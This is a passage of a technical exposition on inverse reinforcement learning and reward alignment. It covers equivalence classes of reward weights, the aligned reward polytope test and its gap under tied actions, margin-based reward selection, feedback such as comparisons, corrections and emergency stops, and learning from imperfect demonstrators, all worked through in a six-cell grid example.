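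The other edge of the wedge has the same problem on a smaller scale. Under the weights (−1, −2.539), the learner may take the short route from cell 2, which lowers the return by about 1.31 under a teacher's weights of (−1, −4). In the hiker's problem, a more extreme example, the weights (0.9, 1, 1) lie along the free direction, so every policy is optimal even though the reward differs from place to place. If the true weights are (1, 1, 0), a hiker using these weights may end up at the waterfall and get 0 instead of 0.9.

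The proposition is true if we require the weights to strictly satisfy every inequality whose constraint vector is nonzero. Any action that is optimal under such weights has the same expected feature counts as the teacher's action. A policy made up of these actions has the same expected feature counts as the teacher's policy, so it earns the same return whatever the true weights are. If no constraint vector is zero, the teacher's policy is the only optimal one, as *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also notes.

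The problem had little effect on Brown and Niekum's experiments, probably because of how their learner scores rewards. Under (0, −1), all four actions in cell 3 have equal value, so their exponential formula gives the demonstrated action a probability of one quarter. Weights inside the wedge can bring that probability close to one, so they fit the demonstration better. A learner that only checks inequalities would not rank those weights above (0, −1).

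### The aligned reward polytope

In their 2021 paper on testing agents, Brown and colleagues correct the claim. They write that membership in the class is necessary for good behavior but not sufficient, and they name both the zero reward and the reward that is zero on white cells as examples. (It is necessary only if the human has a single optimal policy.)

They call an agent's reward aligned if every policy that is optimal under it is also optimal under the human's reward. This protects the human even if the agent breaks its own ties in the worst way. Their proposed test is the aligned reward polytope (ARP), the set of weights with

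w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) > 0

for every state s, every action a that is optimal under the human's reward, and every action b that is not. The counts μ come from one of the human's optimal policies.

For a human with the weights (−1, −4), the ARP is the grid's wedge without its edges, w₀ < 0 and w₁ < 2.539w₀. The zero reward fails both inequalities because 0 is not less than 0, and (0, −1) fails the first for the same reason. Removing a nonzero redundant row is still safe with strict inequalities. The row is a sum of other rows with nonnegative multipliers, at least one of them positive, so its product with the weights is positive whenever theirs are.

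If the agent reports its rewards for enough states instead of its weights, the tester can solve for the weights. In the grid, one white and one grey cell are enough. If the agent reports only its optimal values, the tester can compute each reward from R(s) = Q*(s, a) − γE[V*(s′)]. An agent that can only compare trajectories can still be tested. In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, an agent has to reach a green cell and stay out of blue water. The tester needs only two comparisons, one to check that the agent would rather finish than visit more white cells and one to check that it prefers white cells to water.

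### The proof and where it needs unique actions

Brown and colleagues state in Lemma 1 that every reward in the ARP is aligned. Let R be the human's reward, π the human's optimal policy that supplies the counts, and R′ the agent's reward. The proof has four steps.

1. The strict inequalities say that, if the agent follows π after its first action, every action that is optimal under R is worth more under R′ than every action that is not.
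2. The actions that π doesn't take are therefore worse under R′ than the ones it does take. By the policy improvement theorem, π is optimal under R′.
3. The values of π under R′ are then the best possible values under R′, so the strict inequalities also hold for those.
4. A policy that is optimal under R′ can never take an action that is suboptimal under R, because a better action is available. It is therefore optimal under R too.

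Step 2 works if the human has only one optimal action in each state. The ARP is then exact, because any aligned reward must also make each of the human's actions strictly better than the rest. Step 2 can fail when there are ties, because the inequalities compare optimal actions with suboptimal ones but not with each other. If π takes a, and a′ is equally good under the human's reward, a′ may still be much better than a under R′. Then π isn't optimal under R′, and the remaining steps don't follow.

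The problem with two decisions, to stop or enter and then to take c or d, shows that the gap matters. This counterexample doesn't come from Brown and colleagues, but it takes only a few lines to check. Let the human's weights be (−1, −1). Stopping earns 0 and entering earns −1 either way, so "stop" is the only optimal first action, and c and d tie. The ARP has a single row, which compares "stop" with "enter", and this row depends on what π does inside. An agent with the weights (−3, 1) gets these results:

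| What π does after entering | Constraint vector | Dot product with (−3, 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes c | (−1, 0) | 3 | Passes |
| Takes d | (0, −1) | −1 | Fails |
| Takes each half the time | (−0.5, −0.5) | 1 | Passes |

The agent should fail the test because it will enter and take d, which is worth 1 to the agent and −1 to the human. But it passes if the human's policy takes c or mixes evenly between c and d, because the test then assumes that an agent that enters will take c at least some of the time. Using a human policy that always takes d doesn't fix the test, because an agent with weights (1, −3) would then pass.

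### Repairing the test

One repair is to add an equality for every pair of tied actions. If a and a′ are also tied under R′, step 2 and the rest of the proof hold. In the example, the test becomes w_c = w_d < 0, which rejects (−3, 1). But it also rejects (−1, −2), even though an agent with these weights correctly stops and, if it were inside, would take c, which the human doesn't mind. Nearly every agent that learned its weights from data would fail this test.

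We can close the gap with a one-sided condition that requires the action π takes to be at least as good as the actions tied with it. If π takes c, the test is w_c ≥ w_d and w_c < 0. It accepts (−1, −2) and still rejects (−3, 1). But because the human's policy happened to break the tie toward c, the test also rejects (−2, −1), which is just as acceptable as (−1, −2).

A third option is to collect the strict inequalities from every way of breaking the ties. If the agent's weights satisfy all of them, alignment is guaranteed. Suppose the agent is forbidden all actions that are suboptimal for the human. The best remaining policy under its own weights is one of the human's optimal policies, so the list contains the inequalities from that policy's counts. By these inequalities, every forbidden action is strictly worse for the agent than following the policy, and no permitted action is better. The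 policy is therefore optimal for the agent even without the restriction, and steps 3 and 4 still hold.

In the example, this gives w_c < 0 and w_d < 0, which describes exactly the acceptable weights. In general, it can still reject some acceptable weights, and the list can be very long. Ten states with two tied actions each give 1,024 deterministic policies.

A tester who can't tolerate wrong answers can solve the decision problem under the agent's weights and check that every action that is optimal for the agent is also optimal for the human. This gives the right answer with or without ties. But the tester has to solve a new problem for each agent, which the ARP was meant to avoid.

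### Choosing a reward inside the class

A reward can satisfy the strict inequalities and still lie very close to the boundary. The weights (−0.001, −1) pass the strict test for the detour policy, but under them, wandering forever from cell 2 is worse than the detour by only 0.0059. An agent whose training stops within 0.01 of the best return may well wander, and a human with the weights (−1, −4) then loses 5.9 in return. A learner that has to settle on one reward should therefore stay well away from the boundary. Methods differ in how they measure that distance.

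**Margins in return.** Komanduru and Honorio choose the reward with the smallest sum of absolute values for which every mistake lowers the return by at least 1. In the grid, this makes a grey cell 3.195 times as bad as a white one. Unlike the summed margin, this rule can't give up one state's margin for larger margins elsewhere. In their experiments with estimated transitions, it did better than Ng and Russell's program at finding rewards that keep the policy optimal under the true transitions.

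The rule treats one unit of lost return as equally important in every state, so the mistakes that lose the least return determine the answer. In the grid, one of these is bumping into the edge in cell 2, which loses little return mainly because its effect comes five steps later and is discounted. The rule also depends on the original lengths of the constraint vectors, so a program has to apply it before scaling the rows to length 1.

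**The largest ball.** A second method looks for the weights at the center of the largest ball that fits inside the class. The class is an unbounded cone, so we have to limit the weights, for example to length 1, and then solve

maximize r subject to a·w ≥ r‖a‖ for every row a, and ‖w‖ ≤ 1.

Dividing by ‖a‖ turns each margin into a distance, so the result doesn't depend on how much return a mistake loses or how many copies of a row there are. For a wedge, the result is the line halfway between the edges. In the grid, the chosen weights make grey 5.27 times as bad as white. The radius r is about 0.19, so these weights, scaled to length 1, can change by up to that amount in any direction without changing the behavior. For the 3.195 reward, the distance is only 0.07.

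This guarantee assumes that a change of 0.1 means the same for every weight, but whether it does depends on the units of the features. Suppose we record a grey cell as 10 instead of 1, so that the same reward needs a weight one tenth as large. The ball's center then moves, and grey becomes 12.9 times as bad as white, even though the environment and the teacher haven't changed.

The average of all the weights in a bounded part of the class also lies inside the class, provided the class isn't flat. But the average depends on the shape of the bound. It makes grey 5.08 times as bad as white if both weights must lie between −1 and 1, and 5.27 times as bad if the length of the weight vector must be at most 1.

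| Method | Grey relative to white | After recording grey as 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum of margins, no penalty | 2.54 (on the edge) | 2.54 |
| Every mistake costs at least 1 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Center of the largest ball | 5.27 | 12.86 |
| Average over a square of weights | 5.08 | 11.78 |

The first two methods don't depend on the units here because they limit the rewards of the cells and not the weights themselves.

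In the six-cell grid, the last three methods all lead to the detour, but they can lead to different routes elsewhere. If avoiding a grey cell carries the same penalty as 4.5 white cells, an agent with the factor 3.20 walks through it and one with 5.27 goes around. A teacher with the weights (−1, −4) would also walk through, but the teacher's policy in the six-cell grid contains no evidence of this.

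### Centroids without feature weights

Lazzati and Metelli's average reward avoids the problem of units because it uses limits on values and advantages instead of limits on feature weights. If the expert's policy is known in every state, we can derive this average from the earlier recipe, which builds each reward in the class from state values V and advantages A.

The limits on V(s) are symmetric around zero, so V(s) averages to zero. The advantage of an action the expert doesn't take can lie anywhere between −C and 0, where C is the limit on advantages, so it averages to −C/2. The average reward is therefore 0 for the expert's actions and −C/2 for all others. Multiplying by 2/C and adding 1 turns these averages into the 1 and 0 of the published formula.

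The method makes an assumption about scale by using the same limit C for every state and action, so it treats all mistakes as equally serious before seeing any evidence of how much each one matters. In exchange, it needs only a record of what the expert did in each state it visited, not features or transition probabilities. Lazzati and Metelli also prove that an agent that plans with this reward in the original environment, from the original starting state, does as well as the expert under the expert's true reward.

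The last rescaling step, adding 1 to every reward, is harmless if the task goes on forever, as it does in Lazzati and Metelli's model, but it can change the optimal behavior if the task ends. If the grid's rewards stop at the exit, the agent in cell 3 earns 1 for going up and then nothing more. If it instead keeps stepping right to cell 4 and back, it earns 0 and 1 alternately, which is worth 4.74, so it never leaves. Using 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others avoids this, as does adding a final state in which the agent collects 1 per step forever.

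## Combining environments, kinds of feedback and imperfect demonstrators

A behavioral equivalence class describes one policy in one environment. In the six-cell grid, the detour from cell 2 is optimal only if the grey cell is at least 1 + γ² + γ³ times as bad as a white one. That factor is 2.539 at γ = 0.9 but 1.375 at γ = 0.5. A learner that sees the detour at γ = 0.5 might therefore infer the weights (−1, −2). If it acts on them at γ = 0.9, it will cut through the grey cell, which lowers the return by 1.31 under a teacher's weights of (−1, −4).

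### Intersecting cones

A reward that explains a teacher's behavior in several environments must lie in the intersection of their cones. To compute this intersection, we combine the inequalities from all the environments and remove the redundant ones. The environments can differ in layout, transitions and discount factor, but the features must mean the same thing in all of them. For testing agents in a known list of environments, Brown and colleagues suggest intersecting the aligned reward polytopes in the same way.

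Changing only the discount factor never gives an upper limit on how bad grey is, because the factor 1 + γ² + γ³ stays below 3 and a teacher with the weights (−1, −4) always takes the detour. A different layout can give that limit. Suppose the only way around a grey cell has seven white cells instead of three. At γ = 0.9, this longer detour is better only if grey is at least 4.795 times as bad as white, so the teacher walks straight through, which gives w₁ ≥ 4.795w₀. After seeing both layouts, a learner knows that grey is between 2.539 and 4.795 times as bad as white.

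Larian and colleagues prove that some ambiguity remains however much feedback a teacher gives in one environment. Let V₁ be the span of the differences in feature sums between all pairs of trajectories in environment 1, and define V₂ the same way for environment 2. If V₂ contains a direction outside V₁, some reward is consistent with every preference the teacher could express in environment 1 but violates one in environment 2.

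The proof constructs such a reward from the true weights w*:

1. Take a vector in V₂ that isn't in V₁, and let u be its component perpendicular to V₁. Adding a multiple of u to w* changes no comparison in environment 1.
2. Find a comparison in environment 2 that u does affect. Let c be its feature difference, with the teacher's preferred trajectory first, so w*·c ≥ 0. Choose the sign of u so that u·c < 0.
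3. For any ε larger than w*·c / |u·c|, the weights w* + εu reverse this comparison.

For example, let the true weights for white, grey and water be w* = (−1, −4, −10), and suppose environment 1 has no water, so u = (0, 0, 1). If environment 2 offers a choice between one white cell and one water cell, then c = (1, 0, −1) and w*·c = 9. Adding εu to w* with ε = 10 gives (−1, −4, 0). These weights still fit everything in environment 1, but they rank water above white.

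The proof is sound, but the theorem covers only free directions, which make up a lineality space. In both the six-cell grid and the layout with the seven-cell detour, the feature differences span the whole plane, so V₁ and V₂ are equal and the theorem doesn't apply, although the layouts give different limits on the weights. It doesn't apply to the two white-and-grey grids that Larian and colleagues use as an illustration either, since each has two constraints that aren't parallel. The theorem also doesn't guarantee bad behavior in environment 2, because the reversed comparison may be between two trajectories that the learner would never choose.

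### Choosing the environments freely

An observer who can design the environments can learn much more. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes "representational" ambiguity, which no experiment can remove, from "experimental" ambiguity, which the right choice of environments eliminates.

In the later model of Amin and colleagues, a person has a hidden reward θ(s) for each state. Each task adds a known reward R(s), and the person acts optimally for θ + R. An inequality a·(θ + R) ≥ 0 becomes a·θ ≥ −a·R, whose boundary usually doesn't pass through the origin. The possible values of θ therefore no longer form a cone, and the person's behavior gives information about the scale of θ.

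Two hidden rewards θ and θ′ lead to the same optimal policies in every task if and only if they differ by a constant. Adding a constant changes no optimal policy because the tasks in this model never end. If θ − θ′ isn't constant, the task reward R = −θ′ distinguishes them. Under θ′ + R, every state has zero reward, so every policy is optimal. Under θ + R, some state i has a lower reward than another state j. In an environment where the agent in i can either stay there forever or move to j forever, staying is optimal under θ′ + R but not under θ + R.

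This suggests a way to measure θ. The observer fixes the reward of one reference state at zero and lets the agent in every other state choose between staying and moving to the reference state. The agent stays in s only if θ(s) + R(s) ≥ 0, so each demonstration shows whether θ(s) is above or below −R(s). The observer can adjust R after each demonstration and search all states at once, each time halving the interval known to contain each θ(s). If the hidden rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine each one to within 0.01, however many states there are.

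The method requires a person who never errs, known transitions, and complete control over the tasks. If someone else chooses the tasks, the observer may never learn θ, but it can still limit its mistakes. Amin and colleagues' algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that contains θ and acts optimally for the ellipsoid's center. The person gives a demonstration only when the observer's policy falls short of optimal by more than ε. Each demonstration rules out the half of the ellipsoid on one side of its center, and the algorithm encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid.

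With d unknown weights between −1 and 1, and returns scaled by 1 − γ, the number of mistakes is at most 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε). For two weights and ε = 0.1, the limit is 48 mistakes, even over an endless sequence of tasks. In the worst case, any algorithm makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to d log(1/ε).

Checking a reward takes less work than finding one. Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who knows the right reward can check an agent's reward in only two environments. The tester scales the rewards so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. In every other state, the agent can stay forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability α and to the worst otherwise. If the agent stays, it values that state at α or more, and if it gambles, it values the state at α or less.

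For a state worth 0.6, the tester might set α = 0.55 in one environment, where the agent should stay, and α = 0.65 in the other, where it should gamble. An agent that does both values the state between 0.55 and 0.65. If every state's reward is off by at most ε(1 − γ)/2, the agent's return is within ε of optimal in any environment with the same states and rewards. At γ = 0.9, the tolerance of 0.05 gives ε = 1.

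The theorem counts an agent's complete policy as one answer, so two queries can involve thousands of states. The proof divides by the difference between the agent's highest and lowest rewards, which is zero for a constant reward. An agent with a constant reward has no preferences and could pass by luck, so the tester must also establish that the agent strictly prefers the best state to the worst. The theorem allows the discount factor to vary, but the tolerance must be set for the largest one, and it shrinks to 0.005 at γ = 0.99. The test can also reject acceptable agents, because a reward error slightly above the tolerance in a single state causes a loss of only about half of ε.

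### Comparisons, corrections and emergency stops

People can also give feedback on an agent's behavior without demonstrating the best action. Larian and colleagues turn each piece of feedback into one or more preferences between trajectories. If a person prefers the trajectory ξ⁺ to ξ⁻, the weights must satisfy

w·(μ(ξ⁺) − μ(ξ⁻)) ≥ 0,

where μ(ξ) is the discounted feature sum of ξ. The intersection of all these half-spaces, possibly from several environments, is what they call the "generalized behavioral equivalence class". The table gives examples for a teacher with the weights (−1, −4) in the six-cell grid.

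| Feedback | What it compares | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The shown trajectory with every alternative from the same start | 2, 5, 4, 3, 0 | w₀ ≤ 0, w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀ |
| Comparison | Any two trajectories | 2, 1, 1, 0 is better than wandering on white cells forever | w₁ ≥ 4.84w₀ |
| Correction | An improved trajectory with the agent's own, from the same start | 2, 5, 4, 3, 0 instead of 2, 1, 0 | w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀ |
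| Emergency stop | Staying at the stopping point with carrying on | Stopping in cell 2 an agent that would settle in grey | w₁ ≤ w₀ |

Larian and colleagues assume that an agent halted by the emergency stop keeps collecting the features of the cell where it stands. If stopping ended the episode instead, the same stop would give a different inequality.

With five randomly chosen queries of each kind in a small grid with two features, demonstrations left the smallest region of possible weights and emergency stops left the largest. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

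The order changes because a demonstration provides many inequalities but always compares the best behavior with something else. In the six-cell grid, one demonstration from cell 2 determines the whole class, so further demonstrations add nothing. A comparison provides only one inequality, but it can rank two bad trajectories. The teacher in the table prefers lingering in grey for one step to wandering forever (−8.57 against −10), but prefers wandering forever to lingering for two steps (−10 against −11.41). These two answers alone put grey between 3.42 and 4.84 times as bad as white, whereas no demonstration in this grid gives an upper limit on that ratio.

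This limit matters only to a learner that will act elsewhere, and the experiments never reached the point where the order of the feedback types changes. Larian and colleagues tried budgets from 1 to 20 queries, with 100 random samples for each, and demonstrations left the smallest region every time. Comparisons came close only at about 15 queries or more. The budgets count queries rather than effort, and showing a whole route may take a person longer than choosing between two routes.

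In the theorem about unlimited feedback, the published formulas for corrections and emergency stops omit the condition that the teacher prefers the first trajectory. As written, the correction formula requires all trajectories from the same start to be equally good, and the emergency-stop formula requires stopping at any point to be at least as good as continuing. With the condition restored, every correction and every stop is also a possible comparison, so unlimited comparisons can't leave a larger region than unlimited corrections or unlimited stops do.

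### Selecting environments for teaching

A teacher with many possible environments has to decide where to give feedback. Larian and colleagues' Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT) extends SCOT's greedy selection to this problem. It lists the distinct inequalities that feedback in any training environment could produce, picks environments until they together cover the whole list, and then picks individual pieces of feedback within those environments.

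They tested it in two domains with 50 environments each. One consisted of 6×6 grids and the other of grids with lava, where the true reward penalized distance from the goal, touching lava, being next to lava, and each step. In both, they held out 10 of the 50 environments and repeated the experiment with 10 random seeds. The baseline, uniform teaching, drew the same number of pieces of feedback at random across environments.

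In the held-out 6×6 grids, the learner taught by HSCOT lost no return with any kind of feedback, and in the held-out lava grids it lost almost none. Uniform teaching led to larger losses in both. Emergency stops were the least effective kind of feedback for HSCOT. A map of all 50 lava grids shows an average loss of 0.188 with stops and zero with the other three kinds.

HSCOT also used fewer environments on average:

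| Feedback | 6×6 grids: HSCOT | 6×6 grids: uniform | Lava: HSCOT | Lava: uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

HSCOT covered all the inequalities on its list, while uniform teaching covered only a small fraction. HSCOT's full coverage is expected, because it keeps adding feedback until it has covered everything. Its lower loss in new environments is better evidence, and it used fewer environments, so its advantage didn't come from seeing more of them. But HSCOT selects both environments and pieces of feedback, and comparing it with a random baseline doesn't isolate how much each step contributes. A method that chose feedback greedily from all environments at once would have been a more informative comparison.

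### What mistakes do to the cone

One mistaken action can exclude the true weights, and several can eliminate every useful reward.

Suppose a demonstrator in the six-cell grid shows the whole detour policy but once bumps into the edge in cell 3. This mistake adds the constraint w₀ ≥ 0 to a class that already requires w₀ ≤ 0. White cells must then have zero reward, and only the ray through (0, −1) remains. The rewards on this ray are on the boundary of the original class, so a learner may wander on white cells forever. If the demonstrator also once moves up from cell 4 into the grey cell, this adds the constraint w₁ ≥ w₀ and leaves only (0, 0).

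In an environment with free directions, the cone shrinks to the lineality space instead, which is just as useless to the learner.

A solver won't report such a list as infeasible, because zero weights always satisfy it. The margin program used to find hidden equalities can reveal the problem. It maximizes the smallest product a·w over all rows, with rows of length 1 and weights between −1 and 1. For the correct detour policy, the maximum is about 0.19. After the bump in cell 3, it is 0, so no weights satisfy every row strictly. The solver's dual values show where the conflict is. They are nonnegative multipliers that add up to 1 and make the weighted sum of the rows zero. Here, they could be one half each for (−1, 0) and (1, 0).

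A second program shows whether anything useful is left:

maximize the sum of a·w over all rows, subject to a·w ≥ 0 for every row and the same limits on the weights.

If the maximum is zero, only the lineality space remains. The maximum is still positive after the first mistake, because (0, −1) satisfies some rows strictly, but it is zero after the second.

Neither program can distinguish a mistake from a tie, because a mistake and a tie can produce the same inequalities. A positive margin doesn't rule out mistakes. If the only demonstration is a mistaken step from cell 2 into the grey cell, no other demonstration contradicts it, so the margin is positive even though the learner excludes the true weights.

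### Slack variables

A common repair is to let the weights violate some rows and charge for each violation. Give every row aᵢ its own slack variable ξᵢ ≥ 0, choose a margin m, and

minimize ξ₁ + … + ξₙ subject to aᵢ·w ≥ m − ξᵢ, with every weight between −1 and 1.

In the grid, let m = 0.1 and add the mistaken row (1, 0) to the fifteen correct ones. The twelve copies of (−1, 0) outweigh it. Every solution has w₀ = −0.1 and w₁ at most about −0.53, so the learner takes the detour, and only the mistaken row needs slack.

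Duplicate rows don't affect an exact cone, but they are evidence once mistakes are possible. The repair therefore has to come before the removal of duplicates, or the program has to record how often each row occurred. With one copy each of (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the total slack is the same for every w₀ between −0.1 and 0.1, so the program can't determine whether white cells are good or bad.

In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use one tolerance for all comparisons. They keep rewards between −1 and 1 and require the preferred trajectory to be worth at most ε less than the other. Without a tolerance, contradictory answers push the reward toward zero. If one answer ranks trajectory A above B and another ranks B above A, the worst violation is smallest when A and B are worth the same.

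The tolerance allows useful rewards, but the zero reward still satisfies every condition. Kim, Zhang and colleagues therefore select the reward that maximizes the difference in return between the expert and a poor policy, such as one that acts at random. A tolerance that is too large allows almost any reward, while one that is too small can leave only useless ones.

They apply the same idea to demonstrations, where the tolerance limits how far the expert may fall short of the best possible return. With high probability, the expert is nearly optimal under every reward in the set they estimate from N recorded trajectories. The error is the tolerance plus terms that shrink in proportion to 1/√N and a term that shrinks as the trajectories get longer. The guarantee compares the expert only with policies that visit each state-action pair at most B times as often as the expert does, where B is a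 chosen limit. Raising B covers more policies but increases the error.

For comparisons, their theorem bounds the probability that a reward in the set will violate the tolerance on a new comparison by √(log(1/δ)/(2N)), where N is now the number of comparisons and 1 − δ the confidence level. With 1,000 comparisons and 95 percent confidence, the bound is 3.9 percent. It makes sense for a reward chosen before the learner sees the answers. But it doesn't depend on the number of states or features, so it can't hold for every reward the learner might select afterward. For example, if each comparison involves actions that appear in no other comparison, a reward can match all 1,000 answers and reverse every preference the learner hasn't seen.

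### Demonstrators with stated limits

Slack variables leave it to the program to decide which rows are wrong. If we know roughly how good each demonstrator is, we can use that information directly. Kim and colleagues (2026) assign each demonstrator k a level εₖ, an upper limit on how far that demonstrator falls short of the best return. The possible rewards are those under which

w·(μₖ − μ) ≥ −εₖ for every demonstrator k and every achievable μ,

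where μₖ stands for the demonstrator's average feature counts. The scale of the reward has to be fixed first, because doubling the reward doubles every shortfall.

Such a limit can make an imperfect demonstrator more informative than a perfect one. In the six-cell grid with w₀ = −1, suppose a demonstrator always cuts through the grey cell from cell 2. If the true weights are (−1, −4), this loses 1.31. A stated level of 1.5 implies that w₁ ≥ −4.21, since the loss would exceed 1.5 if w₁ were any lower. The demonstrator therefore provides an upper limit on how bad grey is, despite never showing the best route. If the stated level were 1, the condition would be w₁ ≥ −3.65, which excludes the true weights.

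For their guarantees, Kim and colleagues therefore assume that the stated levels are high enough to keep every target reward in the set. Adding demonstrators can then only shrink the set toward the target. Kim and colleagues measure the remaining error by how far the truly optimal behavior can fall short under any reward still in the set, and prove two bounds on it.

One error bound applies when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. The error is then at most the distance between the mixture's state-action frequencies and the optimal ones, plus the mixture's average stated level. The other bound doesn't need a good demonstrator, but it does need tight stated levels. For every reward under which the optimal behavior falls short by more than δ, there must be a demonstrator that rules that reward out. This demonstrator's shortfall must be within δ of its stated level under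 some reward that fits the optimal behavior, and moving from that reward to the wrong one must favor the optimal behavior over the demonstrator's. Under the wrong reward, the demonstrator's shortfall then exceeds its stated level.

They tested the method on 20×20 grids with 20 portals that could serve as shortcuts. In one experiment, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, a different one each time. They compared the method with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which fits one reward to all the data by assuming that choices are partly random. The table gives the average shortfall, over 20 random maps, of the behavior that is optimal under the learned reward.

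| Demonstrators | Stated limits | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, knows one portal (first experiment) | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| 20, each knows more than the last | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| 1, knows one portal (second experiment) | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| 20, each knows a different portal | 0.043 | 0.550 |

No demonstrator in the last row was close to optimal. The maximum entropy method tends to assign high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes.

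A version for large problems replaces the hard conditions with penalties. Kim and colleagues used it to train a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on arithmetic tasks with five tools. Each demonstrator called one tool correctly and the others incorrectly. The learned model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64 percent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 percent with five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32 percent, below the 50 percent that a constant reward would achieve.

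The stated levels are the weak point because, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, the true levels may be unknown in practice. In the grid experiments, they set every stated level to 0.1. They suggest starting with generous limits and lowering them while checking performance on separate data. This may work well, but the guarantees no longer apply if a limit becomes too strict.

A softmax choice model, like the one Bayesian learners use for demonstrations, avoids hard boundaries altogether. In the version that Larian and colleagues describe, a person who compares two trajectories prefers ξ⁺ with probability

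1 / (1 + exp(−β w·(μ(ξ⁺) − μ(ξ⁻)))),

where β expresses how reliable the person is. With β = 1 and the weights (−1, −4), the probability of preferring the short route from cell 2 to the detour is 21 percent. Such an answer makes the true weights less likely but doesn't rule them out. The result depends on choosing β well and on people making mistakes in the way the model assumes, and Kim, Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a method based on the wrong choice model fails to find the best policy while their linear program succeeds.
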